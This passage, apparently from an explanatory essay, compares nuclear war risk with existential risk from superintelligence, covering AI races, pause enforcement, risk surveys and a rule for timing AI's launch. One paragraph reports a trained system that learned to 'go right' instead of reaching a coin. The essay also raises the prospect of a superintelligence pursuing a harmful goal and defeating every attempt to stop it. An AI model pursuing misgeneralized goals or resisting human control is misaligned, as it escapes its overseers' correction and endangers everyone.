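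Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. However, leaders' disbelief offers less protection as AI improves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes Burdette and Demelash's study to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so warning leaders about it could add to the danger (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). By September 2026 Donald Trump was declaring that whoever wins AI wins. Taiwan makes matters worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status could already bring the United States and China to war.

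Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total effect. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests, as a starting point, that rapid AI progress might be as likely to divide the annual risk by ten as to multiply it by ten. If the risk is now 1%, it would be equally likely to become 0.1% or 10%, for an average of about 5%. This uncertainty therefore raises the expected risk even if AI is as likely to reduce the risk as to increase it.

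In the earlier example, getting through the dangerous period in five years instead of ten lowers the chance of war only if the race less than doubles the annual risk. If the race triples the annual risk from 1% to 3%, the chance of war over five years is 14%, compared with 9.6% over ten years at 1%.

Some experts think the period leading up to AGI is more dangerous than the speed of development. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. If they come from the ambiguous period, there is some reason to get through it quickly. But a country can't shorten that period just by trying harder, because its effort gives others a reason to race too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence and warn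 that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

Aschenbrenner recommended in 2024 that the United States race to build a lead, partly so that it could later use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to weaken the motive for racing instead. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects whoever finishes first to gain a lasting advantage. Their strategy would make a country resilient enough to ride out a rival's success, without holding back its own technology.

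### How stopping AI could lead to war

Delaying AI also carries risks. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* supports a lasting slowdown, if one can be achieved, but raises concerns about temporary pauses. A pause could be followed by a sudden leap in AI, and some states could continue development in secret and surprise the others. A well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of the situation.

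A halt also needs enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, wrote that governments should fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In a 2023 debate, Nora Belrose cited this remark to argue that a pause would tempt participating countries to attack those that had not joined. She also expected conflict among the participants over when to end the pause.

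David Manheim, who defended a regulated pause in the same debate, answered that arms control has often worked in part. Some countries built nuclear weapons, but fewer than would have done so without international cooperation. Supporters of a treaty can also reply that Yudkowsky's remark is about countries outside an agreement. If the United States and China both joined, enforcing it would not usually require one nuclear superpower to bomb the other. However, this reply doesn't cover Russia or other nuclear states that refuse to join, or a superpower that signs and then cheats.

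The last reply is that the risk is worth taking. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls nuclear war a real threat but AI a uniquely pressing one. It points out that private companies aren't competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons, and estimates that an American child born today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school.

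For someone who accepts that estimate, a halt is justified on expected existential risk even if enforcing it is dangerous. Suppose a twenty-year halt raises the annual chance of nuclear war from 1% to 3%, and so the chance of a war over the whole period from 18% to 46%. If one war in a hundred is an existential catastrophe, the existential risk rises only from 0.2% to 0.6%. On the impersonal view, the halt would be worth this if it cut AI risk by even one percentage point. It would have to cut AI risk by much more on the person-affecting view, because it makes a war that could kill hundreds of millions far more likely.

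How a halt is enforced therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls this probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that a race will cause a war. Rendall and colleagues think a moratorium would depend on whether states could verify it and would accept monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so a permanent halt would become harder to police every year. They consider joint AI safety research more achievable because it could succeed even if the powers never agreed to stop.

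### War as a risk factor

War matters much more as a risk factor than Ord's direct estimate for nuclear war suggests. He guesses that great-power war contributes a tenth of this century's existential risk, which comes to about a 1.7% chance of existential catastrophe, some seventeen times his direct estimate. In his conversation with Fitch, he notes that the atomic bomb was invented during a great-power war and that friction between great powers later drove the nuclear build-up. Jebari and Adler add that rivalry makes states careless, citing the Soviet biological weapons programme's accidental release of anthrax in 1979.

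The larger figure, 1.7% over a century or about 0.017% a year, slightly strengthens the case for building AI sooner. Under Binder's rule, with AI risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, using it instead of Ord's direct nuclear figure shortens the best wait from 76 years to 48. This probably overstates the effect, because some of the 1.7% must come from rivalry that leads states to build unsafe AI, and hurrying would make that worse.

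In an online exchange in 2025, one participant feared that an outside shock, such as a nuclear war or pandemic, during a delay would leave the development of AI under worse control. The participant put the probability of such shocks at about 1% a year, and would accept about 0.1% of extra existential risk to avoid a year's delay. Without the risk of shocks, if the only harm from delay were that people went on dying as they do now, the participant would accept only 0.002%. For these numbers to be consistent, a shock would have to raise existential risk by about ten percentage points on average.

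*AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives some support to this fear. It predicts that most people and technology would survive a nuclear war, but that the surviving powers would be more hostile, more eager to rush AI and less willing to consider a pause. A war might also give researchers more time by destroying chip factories, but they would be working in a poorer and more suspicious world.

One person thought the 0.1% figure was too high, doubting that any government would knowingly accept that risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner. They guessed that society's limit was nearer 0.01%, but accepted 0.1% once it was clear that the figure included shocks. Another person thought the figure was too low and that common sense would allow closer to 1%, judging by how much people spend on their own health and how little they spend on humanity's survival. That person also doubted that even a long delay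 would make AI much safer.

The 0.1% figure applies only if the American government is already acting strongly to make AI safe. If control of AI is poor to begin with, a war would do less to worsen it, so delay would add less risk. Even at 0.1% a year, five years of delay would add only half a percentage point. The participant who proposed the figure supported a well-timed delay of that length because they thought it could halve the existential risk from AI.

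## Whether nuclear and AI risk estimates can be compared

The timing rule requires an annual rate for background risk and a probability that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. Published figures for nuclear risk range from about 2% a year down to six in a trillion, so the choice of figure can determine the answer. Much of this spread exists because the estimates are for different events.

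### From nuclear use to existential catastrophe

Nuclear weapons would cause an existential catastrophe only if someone used one, the fighting grew into a large war, and the war killed everyone or left a world that never recovered. No step is certain to follow from the one before, so an existential catastrophe is less likely than a large nuclear war, which is less likely than any use of a nuclear weapon.

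The oldest surveys are mostly about the first step, the use of nuclear weapons. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 (Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024). In the 2005 Lugar Survey, 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that was the more likely outcome even if the 20% estimate was right.

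Estimates for large wars are mostly lower. Shulman and Thornley collect several in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. Martin Hellman put the annual chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis at 0.02% to 0.5%. Luisa Rodriguez combined forecasts from experts and others and got 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the two countries. Ord guessed 5% for a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, and Shulman and Thornley's own figure is about 3%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a team of professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*.

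For the Forecasting Research Institute's newest nuclear forecasts, Williams and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

Few estimates of nuclear risk extend to extinction or existential catastrophe. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which included a question on extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A far lower estimate, from the EA Forum, puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year.

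The table converts these figures to annual rates, assuming that the rate stays constant.

| Event | Estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack within ten years | Lugar Survey: 20% | 2.2% |
| Use in combat by 2047 | Experts in 1997: 29% | 0.7% |
| US–Russian nuclear war | Rodriguez | 0.38% |
| US–Russian nuclear war from a Cuba-like crisis | Hellman | 0.02–0.5% |
| 10 million deaths before 2045 | Williams and colleagues: experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | 0.25%, 0.05% |
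| Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 2022 tournament: nuclear experts 8%, superforecasters 4% | 0.11%, 0.05% |
| Full-scale war within a century | Ord: 5% | 0.05% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 2022 tournament: nuclear experts 0.55%, superforecasters 0.074% | 0.007%, 0.001% |
| Existential catastrophe within a century | Ord: 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Extinction | EA Forum estimate | 0.0000000006% |

Ord's two figures imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction is also close to a fiftieth of their median for the death of a tenth of humanity, while for the nuclear experts it is about a fifteenth. If Rodriguez is right about how often nuclear war happens, the forum estimate implies that about one nuclear war in 600 million would cause extinction.

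The disagreement is largely about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Rodriguez estimates that the famine after a US–Russian exchange would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects a milder winter and better emergency measures, but still billions of deaths. Some tournament forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody has tested the models, which use soot from volcanoes to represent soot from cities. Forecasters who thought extinction very unlikely pointed out that most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote Pacific islands or Arctic tundra.

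The rule is meant to use the annual risk of existential catastrophe, and using the risk of war instead makes the best wait much shorter. In the example where AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, replacing Ord's existential risk figure of 0.001% a year with a 1% annual chance of war cuts the best wait from 76 years to 8. It also raises r*, the AI risk accepted at launch, from 0.01% to 9%. If Ord's figure is right, launching after 8 years instead of 76 lowers humanity's chance of survival by about nine percentage points.

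AI estimates can cause a similar mistake. Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI this century combines a 50% chance that people build human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do. The 20% is the right input for the timing rule, because the rule concerns the risk once somebody launches the AI.

### What the evidence can show

Even if everyone agreed on which event was being estimated, a critic could still object that the AI figures rest on speculation, while the nuclear figures rest on eight decades of experience. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use, because nuclear weapons exist and human-level AI does not yet.

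Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, which makes high annual rates implausible but does little to distinguish between low ones. Under the "rule of three", a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* years, rates above 3/*n* are implausible, which here means above about 3.7% a year. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use in war is 44% if the annual probability is 1% and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one. The record also covers very different periods, and forecasters in the tournament disagreed about whether to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki, since those bombings happened during a world war.

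Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, accepts that the probability of nuclear war can't be calculated from historical frequencies, but thinks that theory and history allow a rough estimate. He considers the annual risk closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. He also warns against treating a long peace as proof of safety. NASA officials made that mistake with a run of successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster.

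Near misses add some information. These are incidents that might have led to nuclear war but didn't, such as false alarms or the Cuban crisis. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) divides the path to war into peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. The early steps have happened often enough for researchers to estimate their frequency, which they can multiply by the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war. If, for illustration, a crisis as grave as the Cuban one comes every 50 years and has between a 1% and a 25% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the annual risk is between 0.02% and 0.5%, the same as Hellman's range.

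Near misses can't establish the annual risk of nuclear war. Bunn notes that President Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war over Cuba at one in three. One such crisis in 81 years comes to about 0.4% a year. If the real chance was 1%, the rate is about 0.01%. A peaceful ending was likely in either case, so the outcome does little to show which estimate is closer. False alarms are just as ambiguous. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of an American attack to be false, which shows both that warning systems fail and that people sometimes catch the failure. The number of near misses is also uncertain, because governments keep some secret and people disagree about what qualifies.

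The evidence is reasonably good on how often crises occur, poor on how often they become wars, and poorest on whether a war would end humanity's prospects. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty. The timing rule needs an estimate of how likely a nuclear war would be to end humanity's prospects, and such estimates depend on argument and judgement almost as much as AI estimates do.

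Researchers have evidence about some early steps toward an AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When its developers moved the coin, the system kept heading right, because it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Cases like this show that training can produce the wrong goal, much as a false alarm shows that a warning system can fail. They are little help in estimating the chance that a superintelligence would have a harmful goal and defeat every attempt to stop it. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. But in an earlier survey, machine learning researchers' answers varied implausibly with the wording of the questions.

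### Asking the same people about both risks

The institute's tournament comes closest to putting both risks on one scale. It ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants first made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them, with prizes for good written reasons. The answers to the long-range questions won't be known for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists them alongside the nuclear results. In these results, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

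| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Shared definitions prevent confusion between the risk of war and the risk of extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction, a difference that separate surveys would hide.

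Asking the same people about both risks can also cancel out some of their general optimism or pessimism. Participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons too, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The specialists' extinction figures are seven or eight times the superforecasters', yet in both columns the AI figure is about five times the nuclear one. However, only the superforecasters' column comes from a single group. The specialists' nuclear figure comes from 13 nuclear experts, and their AI figure from about 30 AI experts.

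After four months of discussion, with money offered for persuading others, both sides held roughly the views they started with. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this lack of change easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group forecast a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group forecast 0.12%.

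The mix of participants also raises doubts. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup. The wording of questions can also change the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on forecasters used to thinking about probability, but nobody had measured it.

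Short-range accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer specialists' forecasts to superforecasters'. The two groups did equally well overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, and both had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 2022 AI estimates therefore look dated, though faster progress doesn't by itself show that the resulting AI will be more dangerous. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* still relied on them in October 2026, a month after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

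The main AI question had the same flaw as Ord's 10%, since it included futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. In a follow-up survey, participants gave estimates assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These conditional figures suit the timing rule better. But the rule also depends on how much safer AI would become with each year of delay, which the survey didn't cover.

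### Values and authority

Even a perfect estimate of existential risk excludes a war that kills four billion people if humanity eventually recovers. By Ord's figures, this leaves out about 49 of every 50 full-scale nuclear wars. He estimates that AI poses a hundred times as much existential risk as nuclear weapons over a century. Shulman and Thornley instead count catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and assume that a full-scale nuclear war would be one. They therefore compare Ord's 5% for nuclear war with his 10% for AI. Counting this different harm lowers the ratio from a hundred to two without any change in Ord's beliefs.

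Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the usual definition of existential risk contains a moral theory, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that people will become something better than human, the view that more happy lives are always better, and the view that the far future can matter more than the present. In his later work, Bostrom counts failing to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

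The definition of existential catastrophe affects arguments about when to build superintelligence. If permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe, never building superintelligence might count as one too, and the definition would already favour building it before anyone had estimated any risks. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what makes it bad. They argue that few people share all three beliefs, though they accept that this doesn't make the beliefs false.

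They also consider it undemocratic to base the study of extinction, which affects everybody, on the values of a small and powerful minority. A company or government that accepts a 5% risk from superintelligence accepts it on behalf of eight billion people. But the nuclear powers also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, so continuing to delay superintelligence isn't a neutral default.

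Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of people alive today, because voters would reject the extreme sacrifices that concern for all future lives could require. This would make the values explicit and give one country's voters some control over them, but people in other countries would still have no say.

Comparing two numbers can also leave out other options. Cremer and Kemp criticise the field for seeming to treat technological development as inevitable. The timing rule similarly treats nuclear risk as a fixed rate that only superintelligence can lower. The median expert in the study by Williams and colleagues thought six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The most popular were a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and reviews of how nuclear weapons might go off by accident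 or mistake. The experts put the chance that governments would adopt either one at only 15%, although they thought $500 million of funding could raise it to 25% or 30%.

The usual reply to these objections is that choosing a launch date already implies a comparison. Someone who launches at AI risk *r*, while that risk is falling at rate *k*, is acting as if the annual background risk λ were at least *kr*/(1 − *r*). Launching at 5% when the risk is falling by 10% a year implies a background risk of at least 0.5% a year, about 500 times Ord's figure for nuclear war. People who refuse to write the number down still act on it, and nobody else can check it. This is a good reason to state the estimates, but even exact estimates wouldn't settle whether anyone has the authority to expose other people to the risk without their consent.

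### Whether rough figures are enough

Another reply is that the estimates needn't be precise if the risks differ by orders of magnitude. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that, for decisions about government spending, it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value.

This mostly holds for human survival. If AI risk starts at the superforecasters' 1%, the lowest of the conditional medians, and again falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is right only if background risk is at least 0.1% a year. The tournament's highest expert median for nuclear extinction, from general specialists in existential risk, is 0.7% by 2100. That comes to 0.009% a year, less than a tenth of the threshold. Some waiting is therefore best even with the pair of estimates that most favours launching early. Including war's effects as a risk factor would raise the nuclear figure, but it would have to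 rise more than tenfold to change the result.

But if AI risk fell by only 1% a year, the threshold would be about 0.01%, and the same nuclear figure would almost reach it.

Rough figures are much less useful for deciding how long to wait. When AI risk falls by 10% a year, each tenfold cut in λ adds about 23 years to the best wait. If AI risk starts at 20%, the best wait is 56 years using the nuclear experts' extinction figure and 219 years using the forum estimate, by which time the model's assumptions are unlikely to still apply. The range is narrower when both risks come from the same group in the tournament. The superforecasters' figures give 47 years and the specialists' give 44. These results are close because the specialists' estimates are higher for both risks.

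The reply is weakest for someone who wants to prevent any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, whether or not the species survives. The superforecasters put the nuclear risk of such a catastrophe at about 0.05% a year. They put the total risk from AI at 2.13%, which is somewhat too low here because it includes futures without advanced AI. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is justified only if the background risk is at least 0.22% a year, which is only about four times the nuclear figure. If the AI risk falls by 2% a year, the threshold is 0.04%, and the nuclear figure is high enough to justify launching immediately.
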